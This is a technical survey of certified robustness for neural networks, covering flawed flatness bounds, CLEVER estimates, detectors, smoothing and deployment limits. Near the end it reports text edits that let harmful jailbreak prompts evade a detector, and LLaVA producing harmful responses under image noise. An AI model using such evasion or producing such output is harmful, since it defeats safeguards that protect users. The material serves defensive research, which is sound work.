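The closed form explains this. As an attack lowers the correct class's probability from 0.99 to 0.5 and then to 0.01, the confidence factor rises from 0.02 to 0.5 and falls back to 0.02. Sharpness is highest where the network is undecided, so it can't be used to tell a confident correct answer from a confident wrong one. The same rise and fall appeared in earlier layers of a second network and in some attacks on language models such as Vicuna and Llama 2.

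In a preliminary test, a threshold on the sharpness of the loss separated clean from adversarial CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy. This would be a weak defence, because an attacker who knew the threshold could search for adversarial images with sharpness typical of clean ones.

### The missing first-order term

The certificate looks weak, and it is also invalid. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Vicente Opazo, September 2026) shows that step 4 fails for the networks the theorem is supposed to cover.

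The first-order term disappears only if the gradient is zero for the particular input. Training minimises the average loss over a dataset, which makes the average gradient zero, but individual gradients can still be large and cancel out. This was not a problem in the earlier work of Petzka and colleagues, where the same matrix A perturbed every example and only the average mattered, but a certificate has to hold for each input under its own worst attack.

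Requiring the weights to be at a minimum of the loss for each input doesn't fix the theorem either. With cross-entropy loss and nonzero features, no finite weights minimise the loss on a single example, because making the correct class more likely always lowers it further.

Opazo gives a counterexample with three training examples. All three have the input x = 1, which the network uses directly as its feature. Two have label 1 and one has label 0. The best classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, with a weight of 0 for class 0 and log 2, or 0.693, for class 1. For the class 1 weight, the gradient from the example with label 0 is twice as large as the gradient from each example with label 1 and has the opposite sign, so the average gradient is zero.

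Now move x from 1 to 0.99. For an example with label 1, the loss rises by 0.00232. To calculate what the published bound allows, take L = 1, a = 0.99, k = 2 and m = 1. The relative sharpness is 0.693² × 4/9 = 0.2135, so the bound is

0.0000109 + 0.0000001 = 0.0000110.

The actual rise is more than 210 times as large. The slope of the loss at x = 1 is 0.231, so the omitted term is 0.231 × 0.01 = 0.00231, which is nearly all of the rise.

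Changing the constants would not fix this, because for small enough changes, a term proportional to d is larger than any combination of d² and d³. So whenever the gradient isn't zero, a bound without a first-order term fails close to the input, where one would expect it to be most reliable.

### Repairing the formula

Opazo's repair works directly with the features. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature vector, and let D be the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. If the features move by a distance t, the loss rises by at most

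‖g‖t + D²t²/8.

The first term is the one that was missing. The second uses the greatest curvature that the loss can have anywhere, which occurs when the two classes with the most different weights each have a probability of one half. Since this limit holds everywhere, there is no remainder to estimate. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving the quadratic equation gives the feature-space radius

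t = 2ε / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²ε/2)).

In the counterexample, ‖g‖ = 0.2310 and D = 0.6931. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula gives 0.0002 / (0.2310 + 0.2311) = 0.00043. The encoder leaves the input unchanged, so the radius in the input is also 0.00043.

The table compares it with the other ways of calculating a radius for the same example.

| Method | Radius at a tolerance of 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| Closed form printed in the preprint's appendix | about 21 |
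| Square-root approximation to the published bound | 0.0303 |
| Published bound, solved numerically | 0.0299 |
| Published bound, half the tolerance for each term | 0.0214 |
| Repaired formula | 0.00043 |
| True distance | 0.00043 |

The numerical solution is the exact answer to the published inequality, and it is still 69 times too large. A root-finder can remove the error from solving an equation approximately, but it can't correct an error in the equation. Here the cruder safe-side formula comes slightly closer to the truth than the exact solution, simply because it gives a smaller number. (The printed closed form gives a radius of 21 even though no input is longer than 1.)

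### The cubic term is also wrong

Restoring the first-order term would not be enough to fix the original bound, because the published remainder also treats the weight change in step 2 as if its length were just Δ. The change is ΔWA, so its size is proportional to the size of W, and the remainder should grow with the cube of that size.

The error matters when the weights are large. Suppose the input has two features, (0.1, 0.9), and the encoder leaves them unchanged. The correct class's score is 200 times the first feature, and the other class always scores 0. The correct class leads by 20, so both the gradient and the sharpness are almost zero. Moving the input to (−0.1, 0.9) reverses the lead and raises the loss by 20. Even with the first-order term restored, the original bound on this rise is less than 0.002.

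The same thing happened in the scaling experiments, where the loss was flat near the input and then rose abruptly. The published ceiling on the radius can't account for that rise because it contains neither the size of the weights nor the distance to the boundary. The repaired bound accounts for it through D, which grows with the weights. In the example, D is 200 and the repaired bound allows a rise of 200, which is sound but ten times the actual rise.

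### The same classifier can get two radii

The published radius can also differ between weights that define the same classifier. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all scores equally, so no probability changes, but it does change ‖W‖² and therefore κ. In the three-example case, the weights (0, 0.693) and (−0.347, 0.347) define the same classifier, but the published bound gives a radius of 0.0299 for the first and 0.0415 for the second.

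This means that κ is not purely a property of the classifier. That doesn't by itself make a certificate unsound, since a sound method may give a needlessly small radius for some ways of writing the weights. Opazo recommends subtracting the average weight vector from every class, which gives the smallest κ for a given classifier. In five CIFAR-10 networks, the uncorrected value started 10% to 12% above this minimum and moved towards it during training. Another standard convention, setting one class's weights to zero, doubles κ on average. The repaired radius avoids the problem because it uses only differences between weight vectors.

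### Tests on trained networks

A three-example dataset can refute a theorem, but the missing term might still be negligible in real networks. To check, Opazo trained five ResNets on CIFAR-10 and paired each with the same 2,048 test images, giving 10,240 pairs. For each pair, he moved the feature vector in the direction that raises the loss fastest and measured the rise.

The table gives the results. The size of each move is a percentage of the feature vector's length, and the two ratios are medians.

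| Size of the feature change | Pairs where the loss rose by more than the quadratic term allows | Omitted first-order term ÷ quadratic term | Repaired bound ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.3% | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 1% | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38.0 |

The omitted term was far from negligible. For changes of up to 0.3%, the loss rose by more than the quadratic term for every network and image. The test did not include the published cubic term. At a loss tolerance of 0.10, a radius calculated from the curvature alone let the loss rise too much for 24.43% of pairs.

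The repaired bound held in all 71,680 measurements, across seven sizes of change. It was almost exact for the smallest changes, but at a change of 1% it typically overstated the rise by a factor of 38. If the tolerance were set to the actual rise at 1%, the certified radius would be between 6 and 38 times smaller than the distance tested, depending on which of the bound's two terms dominates.

The repaired formula is loose for confident predictions because it assumes the greatest possible curvature, while the loss has hardly any curvature there. Suppose two classes have weight vectors a distance D = 1 apart and a score gap of 10. For a loss tolerance of 0.1, the repaired formula gives a feature-space radius of 0.89. The exact radius is 7.7, which can be calculated because the loss with two classes depends only on the gap, and the gap shrinks by at most D for each unit of movement.

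With more classes, the same idea gives a bound that a computer can solve by bisection. If the correct class leads rival j by mⱼ and their weight vectors are Dⱼ apart, the loss after a feature change of length t is at most

log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ + Dⱼt)).

This bound assumes that the features move straight towards every rival at once, so it can be looser than the repaired formula for small changes, but it can be much tighter for confident predictions. Both are sound, so a defender can compute both and use the larger radius.

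### What remains for flatness to certify

Certifying a label doesn't require the loss. The head is linear, so dividing the margin by the norm of the weight difference gives the exact feature-space radius. In the example with a gap of 10, that radius is 10, while the repaired formula gives 2.35 even with the largest tolerance that still guarantees the label. The formula can never give more than 2.36/D, however large the margin, because a loss that starts near zero can rise by at most log 2 before the label is no longer guaranteed.

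A certificate on the loss is more useful when the network must stay confident as well as correct, which the margin alone doesn't guarantee. One example is a system in which a later step relies on the network's probabilities.

The repaired radius still applies only to the features. To get a radius for the input, it must be divided by a proven Lipschitz constant of the encoder. The counterexample doesn't need this step because its encoder leaves the input unchanged, but a ResNet's encoder contains almost the whole network. A loose constant would make the input radius smaller than necessary, even where the bound on the loss is nearly exact. Opazo measured the repair only in feature space and says the tests are no substitute for an input-space benchmark.

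## When is a computed radius only an estimate?

The flatness radius was invalid because its formula was wrong, but a correct formula can also give an invalid radius if one of its inputs is an estimate. That input is usually the Lipschitz constant, because it depends on every point in a neighbourhood, whereas the margin can be computed in one pass through the network. If the estimated constant is below the true one, the resulting radius is unproven.

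### Sampling the steepest slope

The best-known estimate of this kind is the CLEVER score, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed for networks too large to certify. It uses the same formula as Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate, the margin over a rival class divided by the local Lipschitz constant of the score difference, but it estimates the constant from random samples:

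1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the input and compute the gradient of the score difference at each.
2. Keep the length of the longest gradient, and repeat until there are 500 such maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.

The third step relies on extreme-value theory. As batches grow, the distribution of their maxima can approach only three families of curves, and the reverse Weibull family suits a quantity with an upper limit. With this fit, the estimate can exceed every gradient in the sample. However, the theorem describes what happens as batch size goes to infinity and doesn't bound the error at 1,024 points. Statistical tests rarely rejected the fit, but they used only the sampled gradients, so they can't rule out a steep region that no sample reached.

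On ImageNet, Weng and colleagues compared the score with the size of successful l2 attacks on 100 images. When the attacks targeted the least likely class, the score exceeded the attack size for 4% of images with ResNet-50 and 25% with Inception-v3, usually by a small amount. The score is not a lower bound for those images, because a smaller perturbation succeeded. For the other images, the attacks don't establish whether the score is a lower bound.

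Jordan and Dimakis measured CLEVER's error on small networks whose exact Lipschitz constant they knew. On the digit networks, CLEVER's estimate of the constant was 37% too low on average, which makes the radius about 1.6 times what the exact constant supports. (That radius may still be below the true one, because Lipschitz certificates are usually loose.) On the synthetic data, the estimate was 28% too high. Taking the largest sampled gradient instead gave an estimate that was 42% too low on the digits, so CLEVER's extreme-value fit corrected little of the error there.

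*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) found that CLEVER's estimates agreed much better with those of a validated method, whose results are guaranteed. They were about 1% too low on average. But for a 3,000-neuron network, the estimate jumped to 127 at one stage of training, though it was below 4 at every other stage. The validated method confirmed that the 127 was wrong. This error would only make the radius needlessly small, but nothing in the score showed that it was wrong.

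### Slopes that sampling misses

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructed a case where the estimate fails completely.

Suppose a classifier has one input x and a margin equal to x. At x = 0.1, the true radius is 0.1. If a new first layer rounds x up to the next multiple of 1/255, the boundary stays at zero, but the margin becomes flat everywhere except at jumps. The gradient is therefore zero at every random sample, and the score rises to its cap, the radius of the sampling ball. That radius was 5 in the 2018 experiments, which is 50 times the true radius in this example.

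Goodfellow replaces the staircase's jumps with very steep ramps, because a staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant and CLEVER arguably doesn't apply to it. If the ramps take up a billionth of the line, the constant is finite (a billion), but the chance that any of the 512,000 samples lands on a ramp is only about 0.05%. He adds that all functions on a digital computer change in small jumps, and that rounding can turn a tiny gradient into zero. A user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the gradients have vanished.

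Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is a tool for designers who know the whole network and can allow for a rounding layer. They keep the rounding when they run the network but ignore it when they compute gradients, a technique that attackers also use. With this method, on a 121-layer ImageNet network, cutting each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 lowered the average score against the runner-up class from 0.142 to 0.102, so the rounding no longer inflated the score.

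The reply deals with masking that the designer knows about. The score is still not a bound, because the gradients now come from a slightly different network and the maximum is still extrapolated from a sample. The same paper's second-order score, which adds a curvature term, also depends on a sampled maximum. Both scores can help compare networks, but neither is a certificate.

### A ranking without a scale

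The margin can indicate how robust an input is even without a Lipschitz constant. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network *margin-consistent* if its margins rank inputs in the same order as their true radii. They prove that a cut-off on the margin can separate robust from non-robust inputs for every choice of required radius if and only if the network is margin-consistent.

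To see how closely real networks meet the condition, they tested 32, nearly all trained to resist attacks. They estimated each image's l-infinity radius with an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point, then calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the two measures. This is the share of image pairs that are in the same order under both measures, minus the share that are in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs are in the same order.

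The last column of the table gives the false alarms at a cut-off that catches 95% of the images with an estimated radius of at most 8/255.

| Networks | Rank correlation | Robust images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 33% |
| 13 on CIFAR-100 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |
| First exception, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 83% |
| Second exception, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 83% |

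Both exceptions were networks trained with methods that directly enlarge each image's distance to the boundary. A small additional network that predicts the radius from the features raised their correlations to 0.57 and 0.62.

However, ranking images by margin does not give their radii. An image with twice the margin of another is probably farther from the boundary, but the distances could be 0.01 and 0.02 or 1 and 2. Choosing a cut-off requires attacks on other images, and those give only upper bounds on the radius. Even a correlation of 0.85 leaves 7.5% of pairs in the wrong order, and the cut-off in the table is set to miss 5% of vulnerable images.

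Conversely, certified radii can be sound without ranking inputs correctly by robustness. Suppose the margin has Lipschitz constant 3 and two images have true radii of 1 and 2. Their margins can be at most 3 and 6, but they could be 2.4 and 0.9. The certified radii are then 0.8 and 0.3. Both are valid, but the more robust image has the smaller certified radius. Ngnawé and colleagues state that their method provides no certificates, and they suggest using it to choose which inputs to check formally.

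### A certificate that needs the clean image

Another approach is to try to reject the altered input, even though the attack may change its label. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) derives a guarantee for this from the usual margin argument.

If an attacker changes an image's label by moving the image at most ε, the old label's lead over the new one must reverse. When the vector of class scores has Lipschitz constant L, that lead can change by at most √2Lε, so the margins before and after the attack sum to at most √2Lε. A detector that rejects every input with a margin up to this value therefore catches every successful attack within ε.

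This guarantee is complete when L is proven. It is equivalent to the usual certificate because the detector rejects exactly those inputs whose certified radius, m/(√2L), is at most ε. On SortNet, whose L is known, the rule detected every attack at ε = 0.3 and rejected 31.5% of clean images. The paper reports 59.0% for a baseline that uses SortNet's own certified radii. The two rules are algebraically the same, so the radii must have been calculated differently.

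Ordinary pretrained networks have no useful proven constant, so the method estimates one. It runs a ten-step attack on the input z, moving it by at most ε to a new point z′. Let q be the margin of the label predicted for z, which is negative at z′ if the label has changed. The estimate is

L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2ε),

and the simpler of the paper's two detectors rejects z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2L′ε. Substituting L′ turns the right-hand side into q(z) − q(z′), and the test reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0. The Lipschitz estimate cancels out. The detector rejects an input exactly when its own short attack changes the label.

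This is a reasonable defence because the original image lies within ε of the adversarial one, so a search should find a point back across the boundary. Many clean images also have a boundary nearby, which explains the false alarms. The second detector adds a point with a higher margin to the calculation. By the published formulas, it rejects every image the first detector rejects, and sometimes more.

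The paper counts a rejection as certified if L′ is at least the constant implied by the clean and attacked images together, which for the simpler detector is

L* = (q(clean) + q(attacked)) / (√2 × their distance).

A researcher who made the attack can check this condition, but a defender can't because the clean image is unknown when an attack arrives. The share of certified rejections therefore describes a set of test attacks and gives no guarantee for a new input.

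The table gives results, in percent, for the second detector, whose condition uses the high-margin point instead of the attacked image. The last two columns are for an attack that seeks the largest possible margin for the wrong class, the first with the ordinary estimate and the second with the largest of several estimates.

| Network | ε (l2) | Attacks rejected | Clean images rejected | Condition held | Condition held, stronger attack | Same, larger estimate |
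|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 75.0 | 8.5 | 77.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 78.8 | 30.5 | 99.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 99.7 | 9.4 | 63.8 | 11.6 | 92.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 99.3 | 32.8 | 80.4 | 25.4 | 95.7 |

The certified share fell from 75.0% to 8.5% under the stronger attack, whereas a guarantee against every attack within ε would not depend on which attack the researchers chose. The second detector still rejected every successful attack on CIFAR-10 and at least 97% on ImageNet. However, the attack was not designed to mislead the detector's ten-step search, which would be a harder test.

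As an empirical defence, the method works best for small changes. On a vision transformer at ε = 0.1, it rejected all the attacks and only 3.6% of clean images. The first detector took 0.19 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 3.76 seconds for randomized smoothing.

### Rounding errors

A formula proved for real numbers can still give too large a radius on a computer, which stores only a limited number of digits. For example, a linear classifier with weights (1, 1) and a score of 1 has a true radius of 1/√2, or about 0.7071. A machine that keeps three significant digits rounds √2 to 1.41, divides 1 by 1.41 and returns 0.709. An input change of size 0.708 is within the computed radius but can flip the label.

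Real computers keep about 16 digits, so the error is usually far smaller, but Jin and colleagues showed how to find such violations systematically. They found them for more than 50% of inputs to random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and up to 15% for a neural network whose radius came from a well-known verification program. The measured size of the change is itself subject to rounding error in these results. When they used a proven upper bound on that size instead, the rates were lower but not zero.

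Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius isn't a reliable fix. The error depends on the number of features and operations, and it ranged from 10⁻¹³ to 10³ in the experiments. Some violations remained even after subtracting 0.1.

The remedy is to round in the safe direction at each step. *Interval arithmetic* stores a lower and an upper limit for every number, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. In the example, √2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42. Dividing 1 by 1.42 and rounding down gives 0.704, which is a valid radius. The classifier's scores can also contain rounding errors, so a complete guarantee has to allow for them.

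An excess of 10⁻¹³ makes no practical difference for most photographs. It matters more when software relies on the certificate as a proof, or when errors grow over a long calculation.

### Random changes and worst-case changes

Some guarantees are valid but cover only random changes. These are much easier to obtain, because random noise rarely points towards the boundary.

In the earlier linear example, where the boundary is 2.4 away, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 changes the label only 0.8% of the time. The rate is the same for a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images with a boundary at that distance, even though the noise vector is about 23 times as long as the smallest change that flips the label.

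Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify language models against random changes to a prompt, such as typos, markup and formatting. The tasks are classification questions that the model answers with its first token. An example receives a certificate if its margin exceeds the average drop under random changes by enough to allow for variation in that drop. The permitted failure rate is 10%.

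One version uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most 10% of outcomes can lie more than √10, or about 3.16, standard deviations from the average. If the margin drops by 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, a starting margin above 4.16 stays positive in at least 90% of cases. With a standard deviation of 2, the starting margin must exceed 7.32 for the same guarantee.

Zhou and colleagues found that random changes often shift a model's scores in a consistent direction. Subtracting the predicted shift, which they call debiasing, increased the percentage of certified examples (see table).

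| Model | Format changes, original | Format changes, debiased | Text changes, original | Text changes, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9 | 17.4 | 20.7 | 29.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.9 | 36.4 | 8.8 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.4 | 55.7 | 32.4 | 63.8 |

Accuracy on altered versions of the certified prompts was close to 100%, so the certificates were conservative for the changes they cover. But debiasing lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts by 1% to 16% on average, depending on the model and the type of change.

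The 10% failure rate applies even when the language-model certificate is correct, so one altered prompt in ten can still fail. In randomized smoothing, the error probability is the chance that the certificate itself is wrong, and a correct certificate covers every change within its radius. A 10% failure rate may be acceptable for accidental typos, but an attacker who can keep trying random alterations at that rate has a 65% chance of success within 10 attempts and a 90% chance within 22. An attacker who searches deliberately may need fewer.

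## Do these certificates protect classifiers in use?

A sound certificate can still leave a deployed classifier open to attack, because the deployer sees only the input that arrives and doesn't know whether someone has already altered it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, partly for this reason, that certification does not yet make models secure.

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Researchers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but the two descriptions can agree only if the original input is clean and the classifier labels it correctly. Unlike a researcher working with test images, a deployer doesn't know whether an image uploaded by a stranger meets either condition.

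Suppose an image lies 0.3 from the boundary of a linear classifier, and an attacker moves it 1.0 straight across the boundary. It is now 0.7 from the boundary on the wrong side, so its certified radius has grown from 0.3 to 0.7. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) reports attacks of this kind, in which large changes produced misclassified images with "spoofed" certificates.

Cullen and colleagues also give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same label with 75% of the votes. Smoothing would certify every input at a radius of 0.67σ, although the classifier would be useless.

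They conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether an attacker has altered the input. They worry more that users will hear the word "guarantee" and neglect other defences, which would make certification "security theater". They support this claim about users' behaviour by analogy with differential privacy, not with a study of people who use certificates.

They add that a certificate can help an attacker, who learns that no adversarial example lies within the radius and can search farther out. They recommend showing radii only to trusted users, but this does little against an attacker who has a copy of the model and can compute the radius directly.

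### What a deployer gains from knowing the attacker's budget

If a classifier gives the original and altered inputs different labels, their certified balls can't overlap. To obtain a misleading certificate, an attacker must therefore change the input by at least the sum of the two certified radii, which is 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 in the example.

A deployer who knows that attackers can move an input by at most ε can therefore apply the SortNet test's rule and reject every input whose certified radius is at most ε. An attack then cannot have changed any answer the classifier still gives. Mangal, Leino and colleagues proved this in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), two years before the critique appeared. Cullen and colleagues accept that such an attacker cannot change the label, but point out that the label can still be wrong.

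On CIFAR-10, the 64-million-parameter network in *LipNeXt* classified 81.5% of clean images correctly. It was correct with a certified radius of at least ε = 36/255 on 71.2% of images, and at least 2ε on 59.2%. An attack of size ε can lower a Lipschitz-based radius by at most ε, so images in the 59.2% group still pass the rule's check after an attack (ignoring exact ties).

With the rule, the classifier answers at least 59.2% of images correctly even if an attacker alters every image. It answers at most 18.5% wrongly, because any wrong answer it gives would also have been wrong on the clean image. Without the rule, the certificates would only limit wrong answers to 28.8%.

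The drawback is that the rule rejects 10.3% of images that the network would have classified correctly with no attack, and an attacker could force it to reject up to 40.8% of all images. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can exploit failed checks to make a system less useful. If people review the rejected inputs, the attacker also controls much of their workload.

Certified accuracy is also useful before deployment. Mangal and colleagues proved that certified accuracy measured on the test set is, up to sampling error, a lower bound on accuracy under attack for new inputs. The proof assumes that the true label never changes within ε of a natural input and that, apart from the attacks, the deployed system receives inputs from the same distribution as the test set.

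The disagreement is mostly about whether a deployer can know ε. Mangal and colleagues defend norm limits as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, because a classifier that fails on invisible changes is unsafe to rely on. They also doubt that anyone can write down a better definition of "looks the same". If a second neural network judged similarity, an attacker could fool both it and the classifier. Cullen and colleagues reply that real attackers don't have to stay within the norm the defender chose.

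### How attacks and certificates compare in size

Many attacks on vision-language models limit the change to each pixel value, while smoothing certificates usually limit the l2 distance. Multiplying the per-value limit by the square root of the number of values gives the largest l2 distance the attack allows. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the multiplier is about 388.

| Change to every value | l2 size, 32 × 32 colour image | l2 size, 224 × 224 colour image |
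|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 8/255 | 1.7 | 12.2 |
| 16/255 | 3.5 | 24.3 |

Certified l2 radii for pretrained encoders are near 1 or below, so an attack with an l-infinity limit of 16/255 can change an image by more than 20 times the certified radius. A theorem of Cullen and colleagues implies that an l2 radius of 1 on the larger image guarantees protection against l-infinity changes of up to 1/388, or about two thirds of a grey level. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attack that changes every value by one grey level.

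The gap is smaller for small images. An l-infinity change of 8/255, a common test on CIFAR-10, has an l2 size of at most 1.74. *Certifying Adapters* (Deng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared nine earlier smoothing results on that dataset. The best certified 41.2% of images at a radius of 1.0 and 27.0% at 1.75. The paper reports 65.1% and 51.8% for its own method, which trains a small network to correct the features of an existing encoder. Such a large gain from adding a small network needs replication before anyone relies on it. All these figures required 100,000 noisy copies per image.

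Adding more noise would not raise the certified radius enough for large images. With 100,000 noisy copies, sampling error limits the radius that smoothing can certify to 3.81σ, so a radius of 24.3 would require noise with σ of at least 6.4. Pixel values range only from 0 to 1, so this much noise would overwhelm the image.

A deployer who expects attacks of size 16/255 therefore has no guarantee against them. The attacks may still fail, because the true radius may be much larger than the certified one, and smoothed encoders withstood many attacks of about this size.

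Despite the gap, the certificate could still be useful against an attacker who can corrupt only a small part of the data. An l2 radius of 1 covers changes to any 650 values by up to 10 grey levels each.

Physical attacks are usually much larger. Mangal and colleagues list examples from other research, including eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition and patches that make a stop sign register as a speed limit. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each value by 0.5 has an l2 size of about 43. Rotating a photograph can also produce a large l2 change without altering what it shows. For rotations, it is better to certify a range of angles than a distance between pixels.

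### Users change text, not embeddings

A certificate is also of limited use if it covers changes to something the attacker doesn't control directly. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) certifies a small classifier of toxic comments against changes to its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words.

The classifier reads a comment one word at a time. It keeps a state xₜ of 8 numbers and updates it with each word's embedding uₜ:

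xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ.

After processing the last word, the classifier labels the comment as toxic or not based on the sign of a weighted sum. The certificate covers attacks that can change every number in every embedding, each by at most δ.

Let ‖A‖ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. Each new word multiplies the existing uncertainty in the state by at most ‖A‖ and adds at most δ‖B‖. After T words, the uncertainty is at most

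δ‖B‖ (1 + ‖A‖ + ‖A‖² + … + ‖A‖ᵀ⁻¹).

Ordinary training gave ‖A‖ = 1.091, so for 64 words the sum in brackets is about 2,900. Adding a penalty for values of ‖A‖ above 1 reduced ‖A‖ to 0.999 and the sum to about 62. The table gives the share of correctly classified comments that received a certificate.

| Change allowed to each number, δ | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 41.0% | 59.2% |
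| 0.0005 | 9.7% | 36.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 25.7% |
| 0.002 | 0% | 12.7% |

The calculation is a form of interval bound propagation, so it treats the numbers in the state as independent and can overestimate the uncertainty, although Thapliyal describes it as exact. The whole classifier is linear in the embeddings, so the formula for a linear classifier would give the true radius directly. Some of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from a tighter calculation rather than a more robust classifier.

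The bigger problem is that the certified changes don't correspond to changes in text. Thapliyal measured the distances between pairs of embeddings and found that a δ of 0.0001 was well below the average distance between a word and a misspelling of it. A δ of 0.001 reached only the closest synonyms. Replacing one word also moves one embedding a long way and leaves the others unchanged, whereas the certificate covers tiny movements of all of them. Thapliyal acknowledges that there is no formal link between the certified changes and changes in text.

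One could certify word changes directly for this classifier. The score is a sum of contributions from each position in the comment, so a program can try every permitted replacement at each position and record the largest drop in the score. The worst effect of three replacements is the sum of the three largest drops. If the score is 0.14 and those drops are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, any three replacements leave the score at 0.02 or higher, so the label doesn't change. Most language models are not linear, so certifying them would require a looser bound or a search.

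A second detector in the same paper, which has no certificate, shows that robustness in embedding space can be a poor guide to robustness against edited text. It looks for jailbreaks, prompts written to make a language model produce harmful output. Thapliyal first attacked the embeddings of 20 harmful prompts within an l2 distance of 0.5. The average score fell only from 3.681 to 3.675, and the detector still caught every prompt. He then replaced pieces of the text. Within ten steps, 28 of 30 plainly worded harmful prompts escaped detection, and all 30 did when the attack used the detector's gradients. Neither attack worked on prompts wrapped in role-play or similar templates.

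### Tests on commercial services and larger systems

Evidence from live products is scarce. Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that companies still deployed models vulnerable to adversarial examples and few had adopted certified defences. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues still said certification projects had low technology readiness. The closest evidence comes from researchers' tests on commercial services and on systems large enough to be useful.

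In an early test, *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) applied smoothing to the image-recognition services of Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai without access to the underlying models. They cleaned each noisy copy of an image with a denoising network before sending it to the service. They trained some of the denoisers so that other, publicly available classifiers would give the cleaned copy the same label as the original image, and these denoisers generally produced the best certificates.

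The method worked with all four services, but the test covered only 100 images. To save money, Salman and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image at σ = 0.25. With a 0.1% chance of error, this limits the certified radius to about 0.37, even if every copy receives the same label. Classifying one image still requires paying for 100 queries.

Their larger test on ImageNet shows how much accuracy the approach lost. They treated a standard ResNet-50 as a closed service and compared it with a network that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images. Each cell gives certified accuracy, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

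| l2 radius | Closed classifier with denoiser | Network trained on noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 48% (69%) | 62% (70%) |
| 0.50 | 31% (56%) | 52% (70%) |
| 1.00 | 12% (34%) | 39% (62%) |
| 1.50 | 4% (30%) | 29% (50%) |

Better denoisers and encoders have since improved on these results.

Segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image, is a harder test because certificates have to cover many predictions at once. Massena and colleagues use a Lipschitz network and a formula that needs only sorting. The network's Lipschitz constant limits the total change in all its outputs, so an attacker has to divide that change among the pixels. If pixel i has a radius rᵢ, an attack of size ε can change a set of pixels only if the sum of their rᵢ² is at most ε². The maximum number of pixels that can change is therefore bounded by adding the rᵢ² from smallest to largest until the next one would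 take the sum above ε². For example, if the radii are 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.12 and ε is 0.1, the first three squares add up to 0.005, which is below the limit of 0.01. Adding the fourth, 0.0144, would exceed the limit, so at most three pixels can change.

They tested this on street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and compared it with smoothing on an ordinary network. In both columns of certified accuracy, an abstention counts as an error.

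| l2 change | Certified pixel accuracy, formula | Certified pixel accuracy, smoothing | Time per image, formula | Time per image, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 81.8% | 83.1% | about 0.1 s | 62 s |
| 0.17 | 77.3% | 84.8% | about 0.1 s | 63 s |

At the smaller size, the extra minute improved smoothing by only about one percentage point. In both cases, the guarantees cover only small changes to the image. With an l2 budget of 0.1, an attacker can change about 650 of the image's 3.1 million values by one grey level each.

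The same formula gave a much weaker result for detecting polyps in colonoscopy images. The certificate could not rule out the network missing 61% of the polyp pixels at an l2 change of 0.1, or 87% at 0.3. These are worst-case limits, so actual attacks may do less damage, but the guarantee is too weak to give a surgeon much assurance. The network took about 0.05 seconds per image, which is fast enough for live video.

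Seferis and colleagues tested their category certificates for generated text on LLaVA 1.6, using harmful requests that the model should refuse. They added noise to the image but kept the text of the request fixed, and a second language model judged each response as harmful or harmless. For one of the four requests they plotted, the model gave mostly harmful responses, so its output could not be certified as harmless.

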